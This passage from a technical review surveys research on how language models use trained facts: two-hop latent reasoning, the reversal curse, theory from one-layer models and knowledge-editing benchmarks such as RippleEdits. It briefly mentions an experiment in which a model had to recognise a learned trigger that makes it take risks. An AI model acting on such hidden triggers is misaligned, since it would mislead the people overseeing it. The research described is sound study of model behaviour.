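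The model did well on simple functions but poorly on more complicated ones, such as those that multiply and then add. It could also work out the input from the output, although it had been trained only on examples that went from input to output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that it avoided the reversal curse by using what it had already learned about inverting functions.

In another test, the training data gave distances between known cities and "City 50337", which stood for Paris. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single distance revealed the answer. Across five such hidden cities, GPT-3.5 named the right one 56% of the time. It could also apply what it had inferred to questions about local food, giving the correct answer an average probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

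A model could therefore learn what a dravel is from service records, without reading a definition. But these models were trained on about 5,000 examples for each city or function, all in a narrow format, and a rare pump may appear in far fewer records.

### Combining two facts

To catch the impeller claim, a model has to combine the definition of a dravel with the fact that impellers move. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested whether models can combine facts they learned separately. One training document stated that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question was which city Russ's spouse was born in.

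Four models, including GPT-4o, learned the individual facts almost perfectly. They could usually answer questions that required combining those facts if they wrote out their reasoning. Otherwise they did no better than chance, even though the training data included 450 other chains of facts with the combined answers worked out.

A network processes text layer by layer, so it can use the first fact to find the second only if it retrieves the first in an earlier layer. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained the first kind of fact into the early layers of Llama 3 8B and the second kind into later ones. The model still failed, and it also failed when they added training that rewarded it for representing the middle term, Hay, internally.

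But Llama could answer some of the combined questions if both facts had appeared in the same training document. It could also answer some when one fact was invented and the other was real. For instance, Balesni and colleagues trained it to state that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It could recall more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it correctly answered perhaps a third of the questions for which it could recall both.

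A high score on questions about real facts can be misleading. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The training text may often mention Johansson alongside the United States, so a model could answer correctly without finding the year. The researchers excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

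Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, also tried to limit shortcuts, using questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. A model that always gave the most common answer to a type of question would score below 5%. Without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-step questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-step questions, they scored 3.9%, 7% and 34% respectively, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

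Claude and Gemini achieved their scores with the help of filler, a count from 1 to 300 added after the question. The filler contains no information about the problem, but it lets the network do more computation before answering. Without it, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and marked any response that returned reasoning as wrong. He thinks there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

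| Where the model learned the two facts | Model | Correct without written reasoning | Test by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in fine-tuning, separate documents | Four models, including GPT-4o | Chance | Balesni and colleagues |
| Both in fine-tuning, same document | Llama 3 8B | Above chance | Balesni and colleagues |
| One in fine-tuning, one in pretraining | Llama 3 8B | About 20% | Balesni and colleagues |
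| Both in pretraining | Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | Greenblatt |

Newer models have gone further. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, tried 24 prompts at least 20 times each on two OpenAI models from 2026. He estimates that GPT-6 Astra can manage four or five reasoning steps without writing them out, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol two or three. One question required the models to identify the inventor that Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was always right, and Sol was right 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube instead of naming it, Astra's score fell to 70% and Sol's to 0%. The test was informal, and Subramani chose the questions himself.

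Models combine real facts much better than invented ones. Part of the reason is probably that the models that did well with real facts are newer and stronger, since GPT-4 also did poorly on Greenblatt's questions. But that can't explain why the same Llama model succeeded when one of the facts was real and failed when both were invented.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the name that links the two facts. "Russ is married to Hay" trains the network to produce "Hay" as an output, while "Hay was born in Showing" trains it to use "Hay" as an input. The internal pattern that produces "Hay" may not be the one that retrieves Hay's birthplace. Written reasoning solves this by putting the name into the text, where the network can process it as an input.

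If they are right, familiar middle terms should cause less trouble. Scala and the numbers in Greenblatt's questions appear in many sentences in both roles, and this may have taught the network to connect the two patterns. Hay appears in only a handful of invented facts. This explanation is only a guess, and Balesni and colleagues say they cannot explain why one real fact makes such a difference. If the guess is right, dravels should cause less trouble too, because their middle term, moving parts, is ordinary.

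### The same facts in context and in the weights

Models have much less difficulty when the facts are in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues showed this for reversals with their celebrity test. They also built a larger set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, using real-world facts but replacing the words with nonsense, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The model should infer from "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony" that gruds are rony.

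The wrong options used properties that belonged to other categories, so the model couldn't choose by how natural a sentence sounded. Gemini 1.5 Flash did better with the documents in its context than after fine-tuning on them, particularly on reversals and on conclusions like the one about gruds. Fine-tuning alone beat chance on this set's reversals, possibly because the set included related facts. Knowing that eagles have wings, for example, makes it easier to guess that they are birds.

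For some categories, the training text gave only the parent category, and the model had to infer everything else. Questions about these categories remained hard even with the documents in the context. Short definitions require the same kind of inference. If a model learns only that a dravel is a kind of pump, it has to infer the rest from what it knows about pumps. But "pump" is a familiar word, while the parent category in this test was an invented word that the model had only just learned about.

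As a remedy, Lampinen and colleagues gave a model the training documents in its context, asked it to write out what followed from them, and added the results to the fine-tuning data. This improved the fine-tuned model on every data set, and in many cases it beat the model that had the original documents in its context. For dravels, the model might write that a dravel has no impeller and needs no oil. But this method helps most with consequences that the model writes down, and a false report may depend on one that it left out.

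Treutlein and colleagues found the opposite in their tests of hidden rules, where GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 examples in its context than after fine-tuning. But in their task, the model had to extract a pattern from many observations and could not write out its reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues stated the facts plainly, and the model only had to draw a conclusion from a few of them. A definition is also a plain statement, so the result from Lampinen and colleagues is the better guide to how a model would use one.

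### Asking whether a statement is wrong

Most of these experiments check whether a model can produce or choose a conclusion. In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) had models judge statements instead. They added new tokens to two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and trained only the weights that represent those tokens. The tokens stood for items related by equality, order ("smaller than") or inclusion in a set.

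The questions had yes-or-no answers, and some began "Is it wrong that". For example, a model that has learned that a is smaller than b should deny that b is smaller than a. If it has also learned that b is smaller than c, it should conclude that a is smaller than c.

When the training data contained only the logically necessary facts, Llama and Mistral both averaged 45% accuracy, below the 50% expected by chance. Their answers mostly followed the proportions of yes and no in the training data. Shaki and colleagues also tested adding examples of other properties, including false statements. For instance, the training data for a test of whether the models could chain comparisons might also show that if one item is larger than another, it is not smaller. With these additions, Llama averaged 65% and Mistral 60%, while copying the proportions of yes and no would have scored 49%.

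A definition usually describes only what something is. These results suggest that a small model may need examples of false statements labelled as false before it can apply a definition to a new claim. But even the better scores are low, and larger models may need fewer such examples.

Both models were more accurate about order when the items were further apart, even though linking distant items takes more comparisons. Perhaps the models placed the items on a rough scale, as people seem to do with numbers, and compared their positions. If so, they may catch large errors but miss small ones, even when it would take only a few steps of reasoning to find them.

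### What noticing a contradiction requires

A two-step question leaves out its middle term, so the model has to identify Hay before it can look up where Hay was born. The claim that a dravel's impeller needs oil includes both "dravel" and "impeller", so the model can independently recall that dravels have no moving parts and that impellers move, then compare the two facts.

In a similarly structured test, Greenblatt asked models to add two recalled numbers, such as an element's atomic number and a person's age at death. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro got 89% right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7%. Gemini had got only 60% on two-step questions. If the comparison holds, models should spot contradictions like the impeller claim more easily than the two-step results suggest. This advantage disappears if the report gives only a serial number and the model must first work out that the pump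 is a dravel.

Unlike a service report, the addition question specifies exactly which facts the model needs to retrieve. The chatbot experiments come closest to testing unprompted use, because nothing in the prompt mentioned German. GPT-3 scored low on them, but that result is old and comes from a weak model. Even a model that does well on that test is carrying out a task as described, whereas rejecting a false premise means not carrying out the task.

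None of these experiments tested rejection in that sense. Lampinen and colleagues came close with comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". They checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "glon are less dangerous than femp" than to the contradictory "glon are more dangerous than femp". As in multiple choice, the model only had to rank a true statement above a false one. Shaki and colleagues presented statements alone, but they asked outright whether each was true or wrong, so they didn't test whether the models would flag false statements unprompted.

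## Theory and small models that explain uneven transfer

Fine-tuned models can work out that "City 50337" is Paris and then answer questions about its food. Yet after learning that Daphne Barrington directed a film, they can't say who directed it. To find out why, researchers have studied models small enough to train from scratch or analyse mathematically. Their results suggest that a fact carries over to a new use when other training has already connected facts of that kind to that use, even if the connection is false.

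### Knowing a fact and computing with it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided the problem of unknown training data by writing all of it themselves. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a short biography with six facts: birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and the employer's city. They trained small models only on these biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about up to half of the people, and tested them on the other half. The training data included the test group's biographies but no questions about them.

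Transfer depended heavily on how the biographies were worded. A companion paper by the same two researchers, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), found that models trained on one fixed biography per person could complete the text almost perfectly but correctly answered only 9.7% of questions about the test group. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences shuffled, the models correctly answered more than 96%. *Taken out of context* also found that paraphrases were needed when fine-tuning GPT-3.

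*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) gives a mathematical account of such failures in a very simple model. Fine-tuning has to cover enough of the combinations of relation and wording in which the model first learned its facts, though it doesn't have to revisit every fact. If it covers too few, the model can't retrieve some facts in the new format.

Allen-Zhu and Li ran their main tests on models trained on the varied biographies. These models could recall nearly all the birth dates and 98% of the fields of study. Retrieving stored facts mostly worked, even for two facts at once. But a model that could give a whole birth date might fail to give the year alone, because the year comes last in an American date and the model had learned to produce it only after the month and day.

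In classification, the model must determine a property that depends on a stored fact, such as whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. In comparison, it must do the same for two people. For a harder version, Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of 100 fields of study an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99. Below are the percentages of correct answers after fine-tuning on 50,000 people, when the model answered immediately and when it first wrote down the facts it needed.

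| Question | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| What is the field's score? | 1.0 | 91.7 | 99.0 |
| Which of five groups is the score in? | 20.0 | 31.6 | 99.3 |
| Which person has the later birth month? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| Which person's field has the higher score? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
| What is the difference between the two scores? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

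The model could usually replace a field of study with its score, which is little more than a new name for it, but it could almost never take a further step, such as putting the score into one of five groups. It did better with months, but it needed far more examples than a task with only twelve months should require. After fine-tuning on 10,000 people, it could tell odd months from even ones only 75.9% of the time. Writing out the facts in half of the training questions helped little when the model then had to answer without writing them out first.

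More data and a larger model helped with some of this. After fine-tuning on 2.5 million people, a larger model could say which of two fields had the higher score 69.7% of the time, but it still got the difference right only 1.2% of the time. (Allen-Zhu and Li describe both results as barely better than guessing, which is too harsh on the first.)

In inverse search, a model is given facts about a person and has to name the person. The models scored close to zero even when the question listed all six facts and asked only for a first name. They improved only if the biographies had put some of the facts before the name. The reversal curse therefore also appears in models trained from scratch, not only in fine-tuned ones.

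Checking a claim most resembles classification. "Does a dravel need oil?" includes the thing's name, depends on a stored fact and has a yes-or-no answer, just like the question about even months. If the comparison holds, a model is much more likely to catch the error when it writes out the definition first. But the task is probably easier than the table suggests. These models had to learn which fields belonged in which group from the fine-tuning questions alone, while a model trained on ordinary text has already learned that things without moving parts need no oil.

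### How a link spreads

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which models do apply what they learn about some people to others. Each person has a fact, such as living in Paris, and an implication, such as speaking French. The training data gives everyone's city but only some people's languages, and the test asks for the rest.

The model has a single attention layer, which moves information from earlier tokens to the place where the model makes its next prediction. The layer's value matrix transforms what each token contributes, and its output matrix turns the result into scores for the possible answers. Multiplying the two matrices gives one table with a score for every pairing of token and answer. Theorists often train this merged table directly because it can represent everything the two matrices can.

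Huang and colleagues found that this simplification changes what the model learns. They used 20 fact-implication pairs, with four subjects for each pair, and included the implication in the training data for only one of the four. Both versions of the model fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices gave the right implications for the other three subjects.

Many tables fit the training data equally well, and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends towards the smallest. For a merged table, size means the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For separate matrices, it means the nuclear norm of their product, the sum of the product's singular values. Singular values measure the strength of the independent patterns that make up a table. Among tables with the same Frobenius norm, the nuclear norm is lowest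 when there is only one pattern, so that every row is a multiple of the same row.

A tiny example has two invented pumps and is simplified so that each trained score must equal exactly 1. In the training data, a quennet has no moving parts and needs no oil, and a dravel has no moving parts. The data leaves out whether a dravel needs oil, so training can set that score, x, to any value.

| | No moving parts | Needs no oil |
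|---|---|---|
| Quennet | 1 | 1 |
| Dravel | 1 | x |

The sum of squares is 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0. A model with a merged table therefore learns nothing about dravels and oil.

For a two-by-two table, the squared nuclear norm equals the sum of squares plus twice the absolute value of the determinant. The determinant here is x − 1, so the result is:

3 + x² + 2|x − 1|

This is 5 at x = 0 but falls to its minimum of 4 at x = 1. A model with separate matrices therefore learns that a dravel, like a quennet, needs no oil. When x = 1, the two rows are identical, so the matrices can store one pattern and use it for both pumps. Keeping x at 0 would require a second pattern to distinguish dravels from quennets.

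In the full theorem, training makes the score of each correct answer exceed that of every wrong answer by at least 1. For an implication left out of the training data, the margin is at least √(k/u) or 1, whichever is smaller. For each fact, k is the number of subjects whose implication is in the training data, and u is the number whose implication is left out. If the training data includes the implication for one subject in four, the guaranteed margin is √(1/3), or about 0.58. The guaranteed margin shrinks as these examples get rarer, but a single example is enough to keep it above zero.

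In this account, the model learns that having no moving parts and needing no oil go together, rather than reasoning from the first to the second when asked about dravels. This may explain why Balesni and colleagues found no transfer between two invented facts, even after training on 450 worked examples. In their data, nobody else was married to Hay, so no other example connected being married to Hay with the city of Showing.

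### False links spread too

The same mechanism works for any two properties that occur together, whether or not one implies the other. Huang and colleagues tested this on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used invented people and gave the second property for 20% of them. One set of pairs correctly linked cities to their languages. The other four sets linked cities to the wrong languages, countries to programming languages, professions to colours, and sports to music.

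They measured where the right answer ranked among ten candidates, with 0 as the best rank. The true pairs averaged 0.00 to 0.13, depending on the model, and the false or arbitrary ones averaged 0.15 to 4.55. A model that had learned only what kind of answer to give, such as a colour, would average 2. The average rank was better than 2 in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and false pairing, though sometimes only slightly. The models learned the true pairs more easily, probably because these agreed with what they had learned before.

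Transfer therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's judgments are correct. Suppose all the other pumps with no moving parts in its training data happen to be green. The model may infer that dravels are green too, and then reject an accurate report of a red one through the same mechanism that lets it reject a false claim about oil.

### Separate entries for the two directions

Ma and colleagues used the same theory to explain the reversal curse. They proved that a one-layer model trained only on statements such as "Alice's husband is Bob" gives every woman named in those statements the same score when asked for Bob's wife. Separate matrices don't help, because the training data never pairs Bob, as an input, with any output.

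Their remedy adds sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob" and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". These turn the reversed question into a fact and an implication. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" now share a fact, because both have the name Bob. The model learns in training that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice, and it extends this to "Bob". However, the proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", and it doesn't explain how a model would learn that.

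Even when training fixes the reversal curse, the model may not have a single fact that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues tried two ways of training with blanks. One used BERT, an older model that uses the text on both sides of a blank. The other gave Gemma 3 4B a copy of each sentence with blanks, followed by the full sentence. On reversed questions about the invented celebrities, BERT scored 86.4% and Gemma scored 45.0%. On a simpler artificial data set, models trained from scratch in the same two ways scored 100% and 99.5%. All four scores fell to 0% when the blanks never covered the term that a reversed question asks for.

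Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the successful models' internal activity just before they answered a forward question and its reverse. The two states were far apart on average across 20 facts. The researchers also took the difference between a fact and its reverse, and the difference between that fact and another fact, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two. If a model had a general operation for reversing facts, the classifier should have been able to recognise the reversals. But with the method used for Gemma, it couldn't tell them from pairs of unrelated facts. With the method used for BERT, it mainly confused them with pairs of facts about the same subject.

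These results fit a model that stores the two directions as separate entries, but they don't prove it. The classifier was linear, so it could have missed a more complicated operation for reversing facts, as Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge. The model is also about to give a different answer in each case, which could make the two states differ even if both answers drew on the same entry.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* studies models that learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a text. In a one-layer version, learning to fill the blank in "___ is B" with A strengthens a connection from B to A. The model can use the same connection to complete "B is ___" because a word's position affects how much attention it gets but not what it contributes.

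### What pretraining contributes

A fine-tuned model can also draw on what it learned in pretraining. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied how a model that has learned "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can name the language people speak in his city. They propose that informative components store the new fact, upstream components process the name in the question to retrieve the fact, and downstream components map Tokyo to Japanese. The upstream and downstream components, which they call extractive structures, come from pretraining.

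A new fact can also supply the second step of an inference. For example, a model that learns the name of Tokyo's new mayor should be able to name the mayor of the city with the Sensoji temple. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, on both kinds of fact while keeping some layers fixed. The table shows the average rank of the right answer, where 0 is best.

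| Layers that fine-tuning could change | Recalling the new fact | New fact as first step | New fact as second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 only | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| Last 8 only | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| None | 9.10–9.20 | 9.25 | 9.50 |

All three fine-tuned versions recalled the new facts perfectly, so direct questions would not have distinguished them, but the inferences each could make depended on where it had stored the facts. Judging the claim about oiling a dravel starts with recalling the definition, so a model that had stored the definition only in its last few layers could probably recite it but not use it. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* also describes two routes for retrieving a fine-tuned fact, one while the model processes the name and the other just before it answers. Sometimes either route is enough, and sometimes the model needs both.

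Feng and colleagues think that models develop extractive structures when their training data includes consequences of facts they have already learned. To test this, they made up a rule connecting cities to animals. For example, if John Doe "dax" Tokyo, then John Doe "wug" the tiger. They trained models on facts and implications of this kind, then taught them facts about new people. Models that had learned the original facts first, or the facts and implications together, could usually infer the new people's animals. Models that had learned all the implications first did much worse, although they had learned the same sentences.

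They also took the weight changes from the stage in which a model learned the implications and added them to a copy that had learned different facts. The average rank of the right animals for the copy's own facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. Weight changes from a model trained only on implications improved it only to 8.38. So the first set of changes contained something like a reusable rule for getting from city to animal.

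If rejection works in a similar way, a model would have to learn it from texts that use a familiar fact to correct an error. Ordinary writing probably contains far more statements of fact than corrections, which may be one reason models can state definitions but fail to use them to reject a false claim. None of these experiments tested that idea.

Some of the most surprising generalization may have a simpler explanation. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) used Gemma 3 12B to repeat several earlier experiments, including those on hidden cities and functions. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On most tasks, the addition pushed the model's internal activity in nearly the same direction on every token, even in an unrelated passage about the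 Battle of Trafalgar.

Such a push amounts to adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers. Wang and colleagues found that training a vector directly, without LoRA, gave equally good or better generalization on those tasks. For hidden cities and functions, they added the vector only where the code name appeared. They suggest that the model already has a representation of Tokyo, for example, and uses it to answer many kinds of questions, so training only has to connect the code name to that representation.

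If so, a word should be easiest to use when it is a new name for something familiar. A definition that combines familiar ideas in a new way may have no existing representation to connect to. But the vectors are not fully understood. Vectors for the same function varied between training runs, and they had little in common with the difference between the model's activity for the real name and for the code name, which was the most obvious guess at what they would be. In another task, the model had to recognise that it had learned to take risks only after a trigger, and it failed with both LoRA and a vector.

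*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes more generally what models lack. Rats that explore a maze when they aren't hungry can later find the food they passed, which psychologists call latent learning. Language models mostly learn what helps with the current training task, and they often can't use other information in the training text for a different task. Putting the original text back in the context helped with many of these failures, but in these experiments the retrieval system always supplied a relevant text. With a service log, a retrieval system would first have to identify the definition of a dravel as relevant.

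### How far the results extend to larger models

Allen-Zhu and Li argued that the weaknesses they found were inherent to language models and that making the models larger might not fix them. As evidence, they asked the 2023 version of GPT-4 which of two celebrities was born earlier, without letting it write out the dates. It was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1910, slightly worse than the 54.5% expected from guessing. Yet it could give nearly all the birth dates when asked directly.

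Newer models have largely overcome this, at least for well-known facts. In Greenblatt's test, Gemini 3 Pro correctly added two recalled numbers 89% of the time without written reasoning. The biography experiments are still useful as a warning about facts a model has learned from only one kind of text, but they don't set a limit on what larger models can do.

The theory by Huang and colleagues is harder to apply to real models. Ordinary language models all have separate output and value matrices, so this separation can't explain why they make some inferences and not others. The proof also covers only one layer with a fixed pattern of attention. Larger models learn false links from a few examples, as the theory predicts, but they might do so for other reasons.

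Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, provide the broadest evidence from larger models. They tested 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on 70 relations, such as which continent a place is in. They replaced each answer with an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. Then they fine-tuned the models on the labels for some places, without mentioning continents, and tested them on others. A model that learned "crab" for Paris should also give "crab" for Munich.

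The models did well on the new labels for some relations and badly for others. The best predictor was whether a linear classifier could identify the original answer from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Within each model, this measure had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with success on the new labels. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze accounted for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the subjects were, and the numbers of answers and training examples. They call facts that support new learning "active" and facts that a model can only recall "inert".

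A model that recites a definition perfectly may therefore still be unable to build on it. But the study tested learning a new label, which is a different task from checking a claim. Every relation in the study also had at least five answers, each shared by at least five subjects, so the results may not apply to a rare pump that has little in common with anything else the model has learned about.

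## Changing a fact in a trained model and testing what follows

Researchers can also test whether a model connects its facts by changing one of them. If a model uses its knowledge of who the US president is to answer questions about the first lady, changing that fact should also change those answers. This is the idea behind knowledge editing, and the other facts that should change are called the edit's ripple effects.

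An edited model can usually give the new fact in answer to a reworded question, but most of the other answers that should change as a result do not. Training on thousands of generated documents works much better, though it has limits. One model trained this way used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, yet it could identify the same law as false when researchers asked it to criticise a text.

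### How an edit changes the weights

Many editing methods treat part of the network as a lookup table. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) gives the example of making a model answer that Apple, rather than Google, developed the Chrome browser. When the model reads "Chrome", part of each layer produces a list of numbers called the key vector, k. The layer multiplies the key by a matrix of weights, W, to get the value vector, v = Wk, which carries facts about Chrome such as its developer.

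The editing program searches for a new value, u, that makes "Apple" a likely word after "Chrome was developed by". It then adds a correction, Δ, to the weights, so that the same key retrieves the new value:

(W + Δ)k ≈ u

Many corrections would do this, but most would also change what the model retrieves for other names. AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, tries to avoid that with a projection matrix, P, which removes from any key the directions that other facts use. For the key of an unrelated fact, k₀, nothing remains, so Pk₀ = 0. For the first edit to a model, the formula that Park and colleagues give reduces to:

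Δ = (u − v)(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀPk)

Multiplying Δ by k₀ gives zero, so the unrelated fact keeps its old value. Multiplying Δ by Chrome's key gives (u − v) × q / (1 + q), where q = kᵀPk measures how much of the key remains after multiplication by P. If q is large, the correction moves the old value nearly all the way to the new one. In practice, the program spreads the correction over several early layers.

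AlphaEdit's protection is only approximate. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, the model gave the new answer 97.3% of the time, but it correctly answered only 31.0% of questions about neighbouring facts that it had known before. This is partly because the keys for different names share features, such as whatever marks a word as a proper noun. Park and colleagues' method, SUIT, removes the shared part of the key before editing and restricts the new value in a similar way. With SUIT, the model correctly answered 74.2% of the questions about neighbouring facts.

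The key comes from the name, so an edit works only from the name to the fact. The procedure does nothing to make the model more likely to answer "Chrome" when asked which browser Apple developed.

### One edit and six tests

RippleEdits, a benchmark that Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, asks six types of question about an edit. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, define all six. Suppose a model has learned from older text that Joe Biden is the US president, and an edit replaces him with Donald Trump, an example from *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Five of the tests would then look like this:

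| Test | Example question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is the first lady of the United States? | Melania Trump |
| Composition I | In which city was the US president born? | New York |
| Composition II | Who is president of the country that contains the Grand Canyon? | Donald Trump |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the president of the USA? | Donald Trump |
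| Relation specificity | What is the capital of the United States? | Washington, as before |

Logical generalization tests another fact that the edit logically changes. Composition I combines the edited fact with a fact about the new answer. Composition II starts from a different subject and arrives at the edited fact. The sixth test, preservation, applies only to relations that can have several right answers. If an edit gives someone a new sibling, for example, the model should still name the person's other siblings.

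Judging whether a dravel needs oil resembles composition I, because the model has to go from "dravel" to "no moving parts" and then to what follows from that. If a service log gives only a serial number, the model first has to get from the number to "dravel", which resembles composition II.

Park and colleagues tested 100 separate edits to facts about well-known subjects. They compared AlphaEdit and SUIT with MEMIT, the older method that AlphaEdit builds on. Each score is the share of questions answered correctly.

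| Test | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Composition I | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Composition II | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Subject aliasing | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Preservation | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Relation specificity | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

A model edited with AlphaEdit correctly answered every question that used another name for the subject, but only about one in five that asked for a logical consequence of the edited fact. A test that only varied the wording would have given these edits a perfect score.

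The zeros for composition II may come from the way the edit works. The edit takes effect when the network processes the name of the edited subject and produces its key. The Grand Canyon question never mentions the United States, so the network has to work out the country internally, possibly in layers after the edited ones. Balesni and colleagues suspected something similar when their models couldn't connect two invented facts through an unstated middle term. If this explanation is right, an edited definition of "dravel" would help little with a log that never contains the word.

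### Scores that cover different questions

RippleEdits scores are hard to compare across papers. Dong and colleagues also tested MEMIT on well-known subjects, using Llama 3 8B. Their score for logical generalization, 18.6%, is almost identical to the one from Park and colleagues. But their scores for aliases (75.7%) and preservation (31.2%) are much higher than Park and colleagues' scores of 13% and 7%.

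One likely reason is that the papers didn't score the same questions. Liu and colleagues point out that the original procedure drops a question if the edit failed or if the model lacked another fact the question requires. Each combination of model and method therefore gets its own set of questions. Park and colleagues followed the benchmark's standard procedure with only 100 edits, so some of their perfect scores and zeros may rest on few questions.

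Keeping every question causes a different problem, because the model may not know the other facts that a question depends on. A model edited to make Keir Starmer prime minister can't name the prime minister's siblings if it never learned who Starmer's siblings are. It may also have learned something different from what the benchmark assumes. Dong and colleagues describe an edit that changes which university someone graduated from, followed by a question about where that person lives. If the model places the university in the wrong city, it can reason correctly from its own facts and still be marked wrong.

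Some questions are also too easy. In Liu and colleagues' test set, the answers to 1,373 of the 2,959 questions about an edit's effects appeared word for word in the sentence that stated the edit. A model can answer these by repeating a name it has just learned. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on each new fact, its score on these questions rose from 11.6% to 76.0%. On the questions whose answers weren't in the sentence, its score fell from 9.2% to 7.8%. The model had only learned to repeat the new facts, but an average of the two scores would have suggested that it could also use them to answer other questions.

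### Attempts to make edits spread

Liu and colleagues tried to improve the update itself. Their method, PropMEND, takes the weight changes that fine-tuning on a sentence such as "Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK" would make, and alters them with a second network, called a hypernetwork, before applying them to the model. The researchers train the hypernetwork so that the updated model can answer questions that depend on the new fact, such as what year the prime minister was born. They minimise the average of −log p(answer | question) over these questions, plus a penalty for changing the model's answers to unrelated ones. An earlier method, MEND, used only paraphrases of the original question in place of the questions that depend on the new fact.

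On the questions whose answers weren't in the edit, PropMEND scored 22.4%, compared with 12.7% for the best other editing method. The unedited model also scored 22.4% when the new fact was in its prompt. So PropMEND made a fact in the weights about as useful as one in the context, though the model was very small and scored low both ways.

Liu and colleagues then built an easier test from facts about invented people and well-known countries. One person, Adam Jacobson, was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and died in China. A typical question was which currency his country of birth uses. PropMEND scored 64.0% when the test used the same countries and relations as the hypernetwork's training, but 17.7% in the hardest test, which used countries and relations absent from that training. It had mostly learned to make the kinds of inference it was trained on.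 A false claim about a dravel might concern its oil, its noise or its spare parts, and a training set can't cover every such consequence.

Dong and colleagues took a more direct approach with ChainEdit, which works out some of an edit's consequences and edits those in as well. It extracts rules from Wikidata, a large public database of facts, and prompts the language model to pick out those that generally hold. One rule is that the spouse of someone's father is their mother. If an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, the program queries the model for Carol's spouse. When the model outputs "Mary", the program adds a second edit that makes Mary the mother of Alice.

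This raised logical generalization on Llama 3 8B from 18.6% to 58.7% with MEMIT as the editing method. The success rate of the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, but a version of MEMIT designed for several edits to one subject avoided nearly all of that loss. The model itself judged the rules and supplied the missing facts, so it evidently had much of what it needed to draw the conclusions, but it didn't draw them when only the first fact changed. Like the implications that Lampinen and colleagues added to their training data, the method helps mainly with consequences that a person or model has written out.

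It isn't always clear what should follow from an edit. If an edit makes two people siblings, the first person could get the second one's father or the other way round, depending on which family adopted whom. A benchmark that accepts only one answer may mark a sensible inference as wrong.

### Definitions of new things

*Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the editing study closest to the dravel problem. It gave language models definitions of things they hadn't seen in training and tested whether the models could complete sentences that depended on those definitions. For example, a model that has learned that something is a TV show should predict that people watch it.

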